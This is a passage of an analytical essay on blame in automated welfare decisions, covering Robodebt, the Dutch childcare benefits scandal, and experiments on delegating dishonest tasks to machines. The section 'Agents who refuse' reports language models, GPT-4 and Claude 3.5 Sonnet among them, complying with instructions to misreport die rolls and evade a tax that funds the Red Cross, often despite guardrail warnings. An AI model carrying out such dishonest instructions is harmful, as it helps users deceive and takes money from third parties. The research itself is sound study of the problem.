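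The moral judgment in this system was in the fourth step, where somebody decided that people who failed to answer a letter about wages from years earlier should owe the money. Once that rule was in the program, nobody had to read a person's file to decide whether she in particular should owe it. The file might have shown that she had moved house or that her former employer had gone out of business.

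Robodebt meets the second condition. Had officers continued to judge each case, they would have wronged far fewer people, if only because they could not have reached hundreds of thousands of them. The National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), which investigates corruption in the federal government, heard evidence that compliance officers had long used averaging as a last resort. But according to NACC's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), they did so only after a thorough search had failed to produce enough information, and Robodebt left out the search. Staff could also apply the new rule without the software. In 2015 the department tried a version in which they carried out the process by hand, and it too raised debts from tax data when people did not respond. But those staff were following the new rule, so they were not judging cases either.

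### What happened to the warnings

A second ministry, the Department of Social Services, was responsible for welfare policy and doubted the scheme before it began. In late 2014 its lawyers pointed out that the law required the use of actual fortnightly earnings and that averaging might not comply. Its policy staff added that the resulting debts might be wrong. In a February 2015 briefing, officials told Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services and later prime minister, that Parliament would need to change the law. He agreed that they should develop the scheme and work on the necessary changes.

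Within two weeks, officials had drafted a Cabinet proposal stating that no legislation was needed. It did not mention averaging, and it claimed that the way income was assessed would not change. The Royal Commission found that claim to be false. A Cabinet committee approved the scheme on 25 March. The NACC later found that a senior official at Human Services had put unreasonable pressure on her staff to deliver it within unrealistic deadlines, despite concerns that warranted independent legal advice.

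People outside the government recognised the problem soon after the letters began going out in large numbers. By January 2017 the press had reported many demonstrably wrong debts, and the Australian Council of Social Service, the national body for community services, had written to the Minister for Human Services explaining the averaging error. In ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*, Whiteford recalls warning about it that year and thinking "they can't possibly have done that".

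The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government departments, opened an inquiry. Social Services sent him a new opinion in which one of its own lawyers wrote that the government could rely on averaged income "as a last resort" but cited no statute or case. When he pressed for earlier advice, officials handed over the 2014 opinion and falsely told him that Human Services had since changed the scheme to address the concerns in that opinion. In April 2017 the Ombudsman reported that the scheme's rules accurately reflected the law, and ministers later cited his report against their critics.

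Recipients could also challenge their debts before the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. Several tribunal members set debts aside because averaging alone could not prove that anyone had been overpaid. Human Services complied with each decision but continued averaging everyone else's income. It should have referred the early decisions to Social Services for a possible appeal, which might have settled the law for everybody, but it did not. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, so other recipients were unlikely to hear of them. In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz gave Social Services draft advice that averaging was not permissible. The department did not have the advice finalised or act on it.

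Two Federal Court cases ended the practice. In the first, brought by a recipient named Masterton, the department recalculated her debt as nil, hoping to avoid a ruling. It also sought advice from the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, who said in September 2019 that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without further evidence that the person had earned a steady income. In November the government settled the second case, Amato, and the court declared that averaged income data alone could not satisfy a decision-maker that a debt existed. The minister announced that the government would no longer raise debts solely on that basis.

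For nearly three years, then, a successful challenge corrected one person's debt but did not change the program. Officers judging their own cases might also have ignored the tribunal, but each would have had to do so separately. Under Robodebt, a few senior people could keep the same error going for everyone.

### What the scheme cost

According to *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,000 each, and collected about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them. When the department recalculated the debts by other means, some of these people turned out to owe as much as it had collected, or more. They still had grounds to complain about the process, because the government had demanded money without a lawful basis. Others had paid debts they did not owe, and someone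 was at least negligent, so this was an injustice on any of the views discussed earlier.

Families received demands at Christmas that they could not pay, and TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims* reports that the Royal Commission linked the scheme to at least three known suicides. Beach, the judge who approved the latest settlement, writes that there are "many documented cases" of deaths connected to these debts. The settlement therefore covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after someone close to them died, if a Robodebt materially contributed to the death.

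In 2020 the government announced that it would refund the debts it had collected on the basis of averaging and cancel those still unpaid. In 2021 a judge approved a settlement of a further A$112 million for members of a class action. The Royal Commission then made thousands of documents public, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen, and two class members used them to seek an appeal against the settlement. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation, plus costs.

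Beach approved the new agreement on 23 June 2026. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports about 125,000 registered claimants and a total cost to the government of more than A$2.4 billion. Claimants can choose a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750, depending on their circumstances, or ask for an individual assessment, which may bring more. Most of the money has not reached them yet. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* lists the fixed payments for October 2026 to March 2027 and the first individually assessed payments for mid-2028.

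### Lies about the law

The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), which at first declined to investigate them and did not start an investigation until April 2025. In March 2026, the NACC reported that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and that the other four, including Morrison, had not.

The two were Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, and Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services. The NACC found that Withnell told two Social Services officials in 2015 that the scheme would not involve averaging, although he knew and intended that averaging would be central. Wilson intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017, or tried to. She left the 2014 legal advice out of one reply, and in another she made statements she knew were misleading about how the scheme had changed. The NACC referred neither official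 for prosecution, because the law bars prosecutors from using what the two told its investigators, and the remaining evidence could not prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt.

These findings show deliberate wrongdoing, but Withnell and Wilson misled other officials. Their deception was malicious towards benefit recipients only if harming the recipients was the aim or the chosen means. Withnell's false statement helped a savings measure get past colleagues who had objected to it. The NACC thought he might by then have come to believe that the scheme needed no new law, and said the circumstances might lessen his moral culpability. Wilson's statements helped protect a scheme that was already running. Both could have acted as they did without wishing the recipients harm.

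The savings came from the money that the government collected, so an official who knew that particular debts were false and wanted the money anyway would have been acting with malice. The evidence suggests that the scheme's designers were not malicious. The NACC and the Royal Commission both accepted that two officials who developed it honestly saw no difference in principle between it and the older practice of averaging as a last resort. But believing that averaging is lawful does not make its results accurate, and the 2014 policy advice included a warning that the amounts might be wrong. Anyone who knew of this advice and went ahead without checking was reckless, and those who never asked how the debts came about were negligent.

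The claim of innocent error became much weaker in 2017, after the press, the tribunal and welfare groups had all explained what was wrong. When Beach approved the new settlement, he considered an added claim for misfeasance in public office. To prove it, the claimants would have had to show that officials knew of, or were recklessly indifferent to, both the unlawfulness of their actions and the harm. He thought the case was stronger from 2017 onwards than for 2015, and wrote that the people who devised and promoted the scheme had acted in "contumelious disregard of individual rights". Because the parties settled, no court has ruled on what any official knew. In 2021 another judge, Bernard Murphy, had preferred to explain the affair as a massive "stuff-up" rather than a conspiracy, but he wrote before the Royal Commission had uncovered the documents.

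### Incuriosity

Much of the conduct that the two inquiries describe involved neither lying nor ill will. Holmes found it remarkable "how little interest there seems to have been in ensuring the Scheme's legality" and how little thought anyone gave to its effect on recipients. The designers had used behavioural research to find ways to push people online, but apparently not to ask how people with little money would react to an unexpected debt of thousands of dollars. This is close to what Arendt called thoughtlessness. The NACC lists Wilson's "uninterest" in the scheme's serious problems among the causes of her misconduct. This suggests that a lack of curiosity can lead to deceit, since an official who fails to ask questions early on may later have something to hide.

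The inquiries disagree about Morrison. The Royal Commission found that he had allowed Cabinet to be misled. Weeks after reading that the scheme needed a change in the law, he put forward a proposal stating that it did not, without asking what had changed. The NACC said that the proposal was one of 51 from his portfolio and that ministers had to rely on the departments that had signed it off. It added that officials would probably have assured him that the scheme was lawful if he had asked.

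Even if the NACC is right about Morrison, its account of how Cabinet worked is troubling. Members of the committee relied on summaries from the Department of Finance and usually gave little attention to the attached proposals. Ministers relied on the heads of departments, who relied on their staff, and at Human Services the compliance staff did not properly involve the department's lawyers. This resembles what Arendt called rule by nobody, and it existed before any program had calculated a debt.

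The NACC examined particular events in 2015, 2017 and 2018 and asked whether six people had acted corruptly. It found that four had not, but this does not clear the scheme's managers of fault. The NACC agreed with many of the Royal Commission's criticisms of "serious maladministration".

### Hostility to welfare claimants

A critic can argue that looking for individual lies overlooks the malice in the policy itself. In January 2015 Morrison said he planned to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat", and that Australians would not put up with people who "rort", or cheat, the system. The government announced the scheme alongside a fraud taskforce that included federal police officers, and senior officials in both departments knew what tone the minister had set. Holmes says Robodebt exemplified an outlook that treats recipients as a burden on the budget and tries to make their position "unpleasant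 and undesirable". If the scheme was partly meant to make recipients' lives unpleasant, it involved malice, whether or not its designers understood the arithmetic.

The objection is serious, but hostility to cheats is different from wanting to bill honest people. Someone who wants to catch fraudsters has a reason to prefer a method that can tell them apart from everyone else, which averaging could not do. Contempt probably did its damage by making officials and ministers less willing to check. If they assumed that people on benefits often cheated, they would see a large number of debts as a success and dismiss complaints as excuses. Holmes reports that the evidence showed that welfare fraud was minuscule, so the assumption was badly wrong.

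The conduct closest to malice came in early 2017, when Alan Tudge, then Minister for Human Services, responded to the criticism with a media campaign that used information about individual recipients. In a passage that Beach quotes, the Royal Commission called this an abuse of power and said that the campaign discouraged criticism of the scheme. If Tudge's aim was to frighten other recipients into silence, then he chose to harm people as a means to that end. But the program was already issuing false debts by then, and it did not depend on the campaign to produce them.

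The scheme's launch meets the third condition because it did not depend on ill will. The NACC found that the compliance branch was profoundly ignorant of social security law and working to a rushed timetable, and such a branch could have adopted averaging even if it thought well of claimants. It is less clear that the scheme would have lasted until November 2019 under ministers who respected the people complaining about it. Those ministers would have had more reason to listen, but they would also have had to admit that the scheme was unlawful and give up the promised savings, which they could have been reluctant to do without disliking anyone.

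## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, software selected parents for checks, and officials then decided whether to stop their benefit and reclaim past payments. Robodebt's program, by contrast, calculated the debts that the Australian government demanded. Dutch parents had to repay thousands of euros, sometimes tens of thousands, because of small mistakes, and the authorities treated many of them as fraudsters. The Dutch government accepts that this was unjust. How much of the injustice the software caused is still disputed, so the case mainly tests the second condition.

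The Dutch state pays part of working parents' childcare costs. The benefits office, a division of the tax authority called Toeslagen, pays in advance and checks claims later. This arrangement relies on trust and is open to abuse, according to *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a July 2020 report by the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. A criminal gang exploited the benefits system by registering people from Bulgaria at Dutch addresses, claiming benefits in their names and sending them home with a little cash. This "Bulgarian fraud" strengthened the benefits office's focus on fraud, which had been growing since 2011.

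### One family's file

The family in this example is fictional, but the selection and checking are based on two letters to parliament from the state secretary responsible for benefits, both titled *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2021, 2022).

A single mother's childcare costs €1,100 a month. The benefit covers €1,000, and she has to pay the remaining €100. After ten months she has received €10,000 in benefits but has paid only €800 of her €1,000 share. She then takes on more hours at work and asks for a larger benefit.

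| Step | What happens | What kind of step it is |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation | A computer works out her new benefit from her income, household and childcare hours | Automated |
| Score | The risk classification model rates her claim from 0 to 1 for the risk of an error | Automated |
| Selection | The claims with the highest scores go to officials, as many as the staff can handle | Automated ranking, discretionary number |
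| Check | An official asks for documents and compares the claim with the legal conditions | Discretionary method, fixed conditions |
| Demand | The official finds that €200 is missing, stops the benefit and reclaims all €10,000 | Rule-bound |
| Collection | The tax authority agrees instalments or deducts the debt from her other benefits | Discretionary, within guidelines |
| Appeal | A court upholds the demand | Rule-bound, as judges then read the law |

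The missing €200 is about 1.8 percent of her €11,000 childcare bill. If the official had reduced her benefit in proportion, she would have owed about €182.

The official who checked her claim saw neither her score nor the reason for her selection, and so could not defer to the score. The check itself could still harm parents. The office wrongly cut their benefit if they did not send documents or if it failed to record them properly. New applicants sometimes waited months for their first payment. The office had introduced the model to catch errors before parents built up large debts. But as the Ministerie van Financiën concedes, the checks often led to large debts because the office applied a harsh law strictly.

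The courts supported the strict reading of the law for years. Bart Jan van Ettekoven chairs the division of the Council of State that hears final appeals in these cases. He told a parliamentary inquiry that since 2006 it had been "clear to everyone" that the law was mandatory and that even minor irregularities counted against parents, according to NL Times' *Dutch gov't severely criticized in parliamentary hearings on benefits scandal*. Judges in Rotterdam raised concerns in 2014, but the Council did not adopt a milder reading until 2019. In a later evaluation, which NL Times also covered, judges concluded that the courts had suffered from "legal tunnel vision". They cited a 2015 ruling that made parents repay €27,554 because of an outstanding sum.

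The Council's reversal suggests that the harsh reading had always been a choice, even if the judges had not seen it as one. Van Ettekoven also said the tax authority had assured the Council that parents would get payment arrangements. The authority later turned out not to have followed the guidelines on what people could afford and needed to live on.

### What went into the score

Staff at the benefits office developed the model in 2013, using claims that officials had already checked and found correct or incorrect. The model scored each new claim on several dozen weighted indicators, including income, existing benefit debts, having no partner, the number of children and the distance between home and childcare. Most claims scored close to 0, and more than 90 per cent scored below 0.2. In principle, officials were to check every claim that scored above 0.8, and then the next highest.

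A small parental contribution was one indicator that often raised the score. Poorer parents receive more benefit and pay less themselves, so this probably made poverty count as a risk. From 2014 to 2019, officials checked about 79,000 people whom the model had selected across childcare and housing benefit. The Ministerie van Financiën found that single people, people on low incomes and people without Dutch nationality were over-represented among them.

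The model also had an indicator called "Dutch nationality: yes/no", and a "no" raised the score. The Ministerie van Financiën says the indicator was included because of the Bulgarian fraud and because, in the staff's experience, applicants without Dutch nationality sometimes struggled with the forms and made more mistakes. The office thus treated difficulty with the forms as a reason to inspect people who needed help. It later offered more help, including in other languages, and the indicator became less useful for predicting errors. The office removed it from the childcare model in October 2018.

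The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found that the office had broken privacy law by keeping records of Dutch applicants' second nationalities, using nationality in the model, and using it in investigations of organised fraud. It judged both uses of nationality discriminatory because they treated people differently without an objective justification. A foreign applicant's right to the benefit depends on living in the country lawfully, but the model had no indicator for that.

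The authority inspected the model's scorecards and found that the model did not penalise parents for having a second nationality, although some accounts of the scandal say it did. A Dutch citizen who also held Moroccan nationality, for example, counted simply as Dutch. But another indicator in the model was the age of a person's citizen service number, which the office used to tell how long someone had been in the country. The Ministerie van Financiën acknowledged in 2022 that this indicator could also be linked to nationality.

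It is hard to say how many people came under suspicion because of the nationality indicator. The indicator could never lead to selection on its own, and the people selected usually differed from other claimants in many ways. The Ministerie van Financiën concludes that they would probably have stayed in the highest-risk group if one characteristic had been different. The ministry's own conduct was in question, but its conclusion is plausible for a model with dozens of indicators. Parents close to the cut-off might have escaped a check if nationality had not counted. The others still had grounds for complaint, because the office had counted their nationality against them without justification.

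### How much the software caused

Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) makes the strongest case against the model, arguing that racial profiling was "baked into the design" and led the tax authorities to falsely accuse tens of thousands of parents of fraud. Amnesty's FAQ, *Veelgestelde vragen over het rapport Xenofobe Machines* (2021), is more cautious and describes the model as a "small, but important" and neglected part of the scandal.

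A cautious claim about the model's role in the scandal is easier to defend. The office began using the model in April 2013, but some of the disputed demands concern benefits from as early as 2006. Officials also singled out people by nationality without using the model. From July 2013 they requested monthly figures on applicants' nationalities, and in two investigations they obtained data on every applicant of a particular nationality after a report of possible fraud.

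On 5 October 2023, the National Ombudsman, Reinier van Zutphen, told the parliamentary inquiry that the sanctions against supposed fraudsters "were not automated decisions" and that "someone purposefully made that decision." He blamed everyone from the minister to the person who wrote the letters. The Ministry of Finance likewise maintains that staff, not the model, always decided whether someone was entitled to benefits.

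Two parliamentary reports also blame people and laws far more than software. The first, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice", December 2020), found that the authorities had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law. It blamed parliament and government for passing a law that could not do justice to individual circumstances. The Council of State, which also advises on new laws, had warned beforehand that leaving out a hardship clause could lead to grave injustices. The cabinet resigned in January 2021.

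A second committee, whose broader remit included social security, investigated how this could have happened. *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and law"), the House of Representatives' 2024 report, concludes that government, parliament and the courts were all "blind to their inhumane and unjust treatment of citizens". Only one of its six supporting conclusions is mainly about data. That conclusion is that flawed risk-based checks made some groups more likely to come under suspicion, and that officials made matters worse by sharing unsubstantiated risk scores.

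Officials shared the model's scores, which weakens the claim that it only arranged a queue. In December 2021 the government told parliament that the benefits office did not use the model in its investigations of organised fraud, but it corrected this four months later. A team that screened reports of abuse had added the scores to its assessments and could pass them on to fraud investigators. These officials could have deferred to a score, unlike those who made the ordinary checks. The state secretary ordered outside research into how widely the scores had spread and with what consequences.

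To separate the model's effect from the law's, suppose first that the office had kept the model but reclaimed money in proportion to the error. The mother in the example would have waited for her increase and then owed €182. The office would still have discriminated in choosing whom to check, but €200 would not have ruined her.

If the office had kept the harsh rule but chosen claims at random, its staff could still have checked only as many claims as before. But the model, if it worked as intended, found more errors per check than random selection would have. Since a family could lose its whole benefit over even a small error, a more accurate model meant more ruined families. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how many more, and random selection may not be the right comparison, because the office might have used tips or its staff's suspicions instead.

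The case against the software is strong for the discriminatory checks but weaker for the ruinous demands. Van Zutphen was right that officials signed the demands, but like the Australian staff who carried out Robodebt's process by hand, they applied a rule instead of judging what each parent deserved.

The office's computers also automatically produced and sent some of the letters asking parents for evidence, in what Eerenberg (2026), now the state secretary responsible for redress, calls mass processes. A parent who did not reply could lose the benefit. These automated letters were closer to Robodebt than the risk model was, and they became important when the government had to decide whom to compensate.

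### Redress and doubtful cases

Parents could apply for redress until the end of 2023. About 69,000 people came forward, and the government recognised more than 43,000 as victims. By February 2026 it had completed a full assessment for all of them, according to Rijksoverheid's *Alle gedupeerde ouders hebben de integrale beoordeling doorlopen*. Each receives at least €30,000 and gets back any money wrongly collected. About 7,400 were contesting their assessments.

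Many parents had lost things that these payments did not cover, such as a home or a job. Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes*, from the following month, reports about 19,000 claims for additional damage, of which the government had settled 3,300. The government expected the whole operation to cost no more than €11.6 billion, according to answers to parliament reproduced on berthub.eu.

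Some people may have been wrongly recognised as victims. On 24 June 2026 the district court of Midden-Nederland ruled on a claim by two adult children whose family had received €718,250 in all. The tax authority had reclaimed tens of thousands of euros from their mother for the years 2006 to 2009, and the redress scheme had accepted that the authority gave her no warning. But an internal record showed that the authority had repeatedly written to ask for evidence, and the court found the demands high but lawful. The children's lawyer expected to appeal. The news site Welingelichte Kringen relays reporting by the newspaper *NRC* that thousands of parents may have received compensation in error for similar reasons.

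Eerenberg disputes that the ruling shows it was a mistake to compensate the family. The record proves that the office sent a standard letter, but it doesn't show whether or how the parent replied. He also points out that a civil court does not decide who counts as a victim under the scheme. When the government designed the scheme in 2020, it assumed that its records of letters were incomplete and made the parent's account the deciding evidence. He says it was a political choice to treat not having received a letter as grounds for compensation.

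This was a defensible choice for a government that had spent years disbelieving parents. But it means that 43,000 people qualified under generous rules, and the benefits office may have wronged fewer than that. Nobody knows how many it wronged, because finding out would mean reassessing the parents one by one, which Eerenberg has ruled out as impractical and likely to cause great distress.

Other cases leave little doubt about the injustice. On 25 November 2026 the district court in The Hague held the state liable to three children for the way it had treated their mother. The tax authority had reclaimed, offset or withheld more than €200,000 of her childcare benefit for eight years, and only part of this was justified. De Dagelijkse Standaard's *Kinderen van toeslagenmoeder die €197.092 kreeg, winnen nu zelf van de Staat* reports that the authorities began seizing her wages in 2017, leaving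 her €1,359 a month out of about €3,718 before tax. She said she had twice lost her home because of the debts, and the state did not contradict her.

The state had already accepted liability to the mother. The rules on childcare benefit protect only the parent who applies, so the children's claim needed another legal basis. Blik op Nieuws' *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden* explains that the court relied on the United Nations convention that requires governments to consider children's interests. The state could have foreseen that its demands would cause the whole family serious financial trouble, and it gave too little weight to the children. The court stressed that this was an exceptional case and did not make the state liable to every affected child. It has yet to establish the children's losses. *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank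 Den Haag* (Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026) records that three members of parliament raised the ruling with the state secretary on 3 December.

The authorities also placed children from some affected families in care. Recent estimates put the number of these children at nearly 5,000, according to EenVandaag's *Kinderen toeslagenaffaire willen onderzoek naar hun uithuisplaatsing*. A committee concluded in 2025 that the scandal had played a large part in many of these placements. Debt had put the families under severe stress, and youth services often decided that the children would be better off elsewhere.

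### Institutional bias

About 34,000 parents qualified for redress in at least one year because of "institutional bias". An institution is biased in this sense when its procedures treat people as suspects, regardless of what its officials think of them. An unprejudiced official could send a foreign mother's claim for an extra check because the model had ranked it near the top of the list, and then reclaim her whole benefit because the rule required it.

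The office's conduct was far from innocent, though it was not malicious. In 2013 the deputy ombudsman questioned the nationality indicator and, after hearing the office's explanation, said that the risk rules could still discriminate in practice. In 2017 the National Ombudsman called the office's methods disproportionately harsh. An official advisory committee later concluded that the office had deliberately sought the limits of enforcement and crossed them. Those who continued after such warnings were at least reckless, and some must have known what the demands were doing to families.

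The tax authority also gave false information to its regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. In July 2017 it said that it held no data on Dutch applicants' second nationalities and did not use nationality to select people for extra checks. The director of the benefits office admitted in 2019 that these answers were wrong or incomplete. Nextens' *Fiscus werkte tegen in het onderzoek van de Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens* reports that the regulator's chairman, Aleid Wolfsen, said the tax authority had misled his investigators several times. Even if the false answers were deliberate, protecting the office from scrutiny is a different aim from harming parents.

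The word "Blind" in the title of the 2024 committee's report is in one respect too kind, because the report finds that the administrative courts knew of the policy's devastating results and ignored them. In the terms used for the housing official, the judges had knowledge of harm, with the excuse that they believed the law left them no choice. According to the report, officials also had a financial motive to look for fraud even where there was none, because the government justified spending on enforcement by the money it would recover.

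Blaming "institutional bias" can become a way of accusing nobody, and Van Zutphen usefully counters this by insisting that "someone" made each decision. A minister could have prevented much of the harm by proposing a hardship clause, a manager by removing the nationality indicator, and a judge by adopting the milder reading sooner.

The way the practice ended also suggests that it did not depend on hostility. The benefits office applied the law strictly, reclaiming a whole year's benefit over a small unpaid bill, until the end of 2019, shortly after the Council of State had changed its interpretation of the law. The ruling was not the only pressure on the office, since newspapers and parliament were also discussing the scandal by then. But the office could end the practice without replacing its officials or changing how they felt about parents.

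## Experiments on handing dishonest tasks to machines

Nobody can rerun the Dutch scandal without the risk model to see how many families would have escaped ruin. The effect of Robodebt's software is also hard to isolate, because the Australian government changed the rule, the number of reviews and the burden of proof when it introduced the software. Experimenters can isolate the effect of delegation by randomly assigning people either to do a task themselves or to hand it to a machine. Any difference larger than chance then comes from the delegation.

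*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments, in four main studies, on handing machines tasks where lying earns money. The researchers recruited participants online from the United States.

### Four ways to report a die roll

In the basic task, participants watched ten rolls of a die on a screen and reported each result. They earned 1 cent for each point they reported, so a one earned 1 cent and a six earned 6. Everyone saw the same ten rolls, which added up to 35, so honest reports earned 35 cents and reporting ten sixes earned 60.

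In the first study, the researchers randomly divided 597 people into four groups. People in one group reported the rolls themselves. The other three groups had to leave the reporting to a simple program, and each instructed it in a different way.

| Who reports | What the participant does | Participants | Honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participant | Reports each roll | 152 | 95% |
| A program given explicit rules | States which number to report for each face of the die | 142 | about 75% |
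| A program given training data | Picks one of three sets of example reports: accurate, sometimes inflated, or all sixes | 150 | about 50% |
| A program given a broad goal | Sets a seven-step dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | 153 | about 15% |

In the second study, with 801 people, participants in the three delegation groups could choose whether to use the program. About half of each group did, and they were about as honest as people who gave the same kind of instruction in the first study. The first study is better evidence that delegation causes cheating, since people who choose to delegate may be less honest to begin with.

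The fall from 95 to 15 per cent probably overstates the effect of the dial. Köbis and colleagues counted participants as honest only if they chose the setting at the accurate end, so someone who set the dial at random would count as a cheat six times out of seven. But they also compared the size of the reported rolls, and their main findings held.

The researchers had not expected so much cheating under explicit rules. A participant who tells the program to report a six whenever the die shows a one has spelled out the lie, which should feel about as bad as telling it. Yet about a quarter of the participants who wrote explicit rules cheated, compared with one in twenty of those who reported for themselves. Having a program make the report seems to have made lying easier, even when the instructions were clear.

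### Profiting from a lie nobody spelled out

The researchers' explanation is that many people pass up chances to cheat because they don't want to seem dishonest to themselves or others. A participant who sets the dial to profit partly avoids seeming dishonest, because the program works out which rolls to misreport. He can collect the extra money and tell himself that he only asked for a good result. Köbis and colleagues give a commercial example in which ride-hailing software, set to maximise profit, created artificial price surges by prompting drivers to relocate. A manager could profit from these surges without having proposed them.

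The evidence for this explanation is indirect. Cheating increased as the instructions became vaguer, but participants' answers to questions about guilt and other moral emotions showed no clear pattern. Vagueness also can't explain the extra cheating under explicit rules.

The psychologist Albert Bandura used the term "moral disengagement" for the ways in which people manage to break their own moral standards without condemning themselves. *It's Not My Responsibility* (2025), an unrefereed paper on algorithms in the workplace, lists seven of them. People may shift responsibility to an authority or a system, spread it across a group, claim a moral purpose, compare their conduct with something worse, play down the harm, deny the victims' humanity, or blame the victims. The dial makes it easy to shift responsibility to a system. Officials who assumed that people with Robodebt debts had cheated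 were blaming the victims.

Disengagement differs from what Arendt called thoughtlessness, because a disengaged person has some sense that the act is wrong and finds an excuse not to mind. Asking a thoughtless official to imagine the claimant's position might help, but with a disengaged official it may be more effective to remove the excuse. Köbis and colleagues therefore recommend avoiding forms of instruction that let people claim not to know what the machine would do. They also suggest that people should always be free not to delegate, since 74 per cent of participants in the later studies said they would rather do such a task themselves in future.

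### Agents who refuse

In the third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, once for a human agent and once for a language model. Participants said they had intended about a quarter of the instructions to ask for some cheating. The researchers found no evidence that people asked for more cheating from machines than from humans.

The machine agents followed dishonest instructions more often than the human agents did. The researchers gave the instructions to 975 other participants and to GPT-4, and later tested three more models. When told to cheat as much as possible, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98 per cent of the time and Llama 3.3 did so 79 per cent of the time. Many of the human agents reported the rolls honestly instead, although they could earn up to 50 cents by doing what the writer wanted. The pattern was the same when people received instructions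 meant for machines and vice versa.

The fourth study replaced the die task with a tax task. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then declared their earnings, knowing that 35 per cent of the declared amount would go to the Red Cross. In this study, people did ask machines to cheat slightly more than human agents. On average, they wanted a machine to declare 82.9 per cent of their income and a human agent to declare 85.0 per cent. The models carried out about 60 per cent of the instructions to declare nothing, a smaller share than in the die task, perhaps because tax evasion is a more familiar wrong. Across the two tasks, human agents carried out only about 25 to 40 per cent of the instructions to cheat fully.

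Köbis and colleagues also tried adding short warnings to the model as guardrails. One was a general reminder about fairness and integrity, another said that misreporting was dishonest, and a third prohibited it outright. They placed each warning either in the background instructions that a company gives a model or at the end of the user's message. In the die task, GPT-4 mostly stopped cheating whichever warning it received. The other three models usually kept cheating unless the outright prohibition appeared at the end of the user's message. That safeguard is impractical because a user who wants the model to cheat will not add a sentence forbidding it. The newest of the four models dates from December 2024, so these results may not hold for current ones.

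The human refusals support Arendt's point about withheld cooperation because they suggest that some clerks a ministry replaces with software would have refused a dishonest order.

Delegation can also encourage selfishness when the agent is human. In an experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, people who had to choose someone to divide money on their behalf tended to pick agents who gave little away, and donations fell. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022) describes that experiment but reports the opposite effect with artificial agents. Its participants played a game in which a group must pay enough into a common fund or risk losing what its members have kept, and they cooperated more when they delegated. The effect of delegation therefore depends partly on what the task rewards.

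### Neither malicious nor innocent

Köbis and colleagues expect machine delegation to increase unethical behaviour because it lowers the moral and practical barriers, "not out of malice". Their participants wanted a few extra cents and bore no one ill will, but they were not innocent. When the researchers showed the three sets of training data to a separate group, most people correctly predicted what a program trained on each would do. A participant who chose the set with all sixes therefore very probably knew that the program would give false reports. Someone who set the dial halfway knew less about what the program would report, and was closer to recklessness.

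It is less clear whether these experiments meet all three conditions. The die task has no obvious victim, since the bonuses came from researchers studying cheating, so it hardly contains an injustice. The tax version has a victim in the Red Cross, but the charity loses the same money that the cheat keeps. Someone who asks for full cheating on this tax therefore comes close to malice by the standard applied to Robodebt, even if he likes the Red Cross. The experiments do establish part of the second condition, that delegation can change how people behave.

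Cheating on the die could earn participants at most 25 cents. People might be more careful if a lie could make someone lose their home, or more tempted if it could earn them a promotion. The participants were also anonymous to one another and worked without a manager or colleagues. Köbis and colleagues note that, in other studies, cheating in the die task predicted real-world behaviour such as dodging fares on public transport, but fare-dodging is also a small wrong with no visible victim.

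Because the experiments had no identifiable victim, they are a better guide to how some officials behave than others. A caseworker who meets the tenant she is about to evict is in a very different position from a participant turning a dial. The designers of Robodebt were in a more similar position, because they planned hundreds of thousands of reviews of people they would never meet.

Lying for gain is also an imperfect model of injustice. The designers of Robodebt gave a computer an explicit rule, which some of them believed was lawful, and did not ask it to lie. The vague goal was the demand for savings, which ministers passed to departments and managers passed to staff. The dial is a better model of that demand than of the averaging program.

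### Moral advice from chatbots

Caseworkers often receive recommendations from a machine instead of giving it instructions, so it matters whether they defer to it. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it, might be weaker on moral questions if people are more reluctant to give up their own judgment on them.

In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) tested this on the well-known dilemma of whether to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley that will otherwise kill five people. Each of 1,269 participants first read advice for or against pushing him, attributed either to ChatGPT or to a "moral advisor" and given with or without an argument.

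| Source of the advice | Approved of pushing after advice to push | Approved of pushing after advice not to |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with an argument | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, without an argument | 77% | 23% |
| Moral advisor, with an argument | 75% | 18% |
| Moral advisor, without an argument | 78% | 19% |

The advice had a very large effect, but neither the argument nor the source made a statistically significant difference. Krügel and colleagues conclude that people welcome any advice that offers a way out of a dilemma, and that chatbots make such advice easy to get. They ran the experiment in 2023 with answers ChatGPT gave in December 2022, and they note that ChatGPT no longer takes sides in this dilemma. Few people have settled views about whether to push a stranger off a bridge, which may have made these participants unusually easy to sway.

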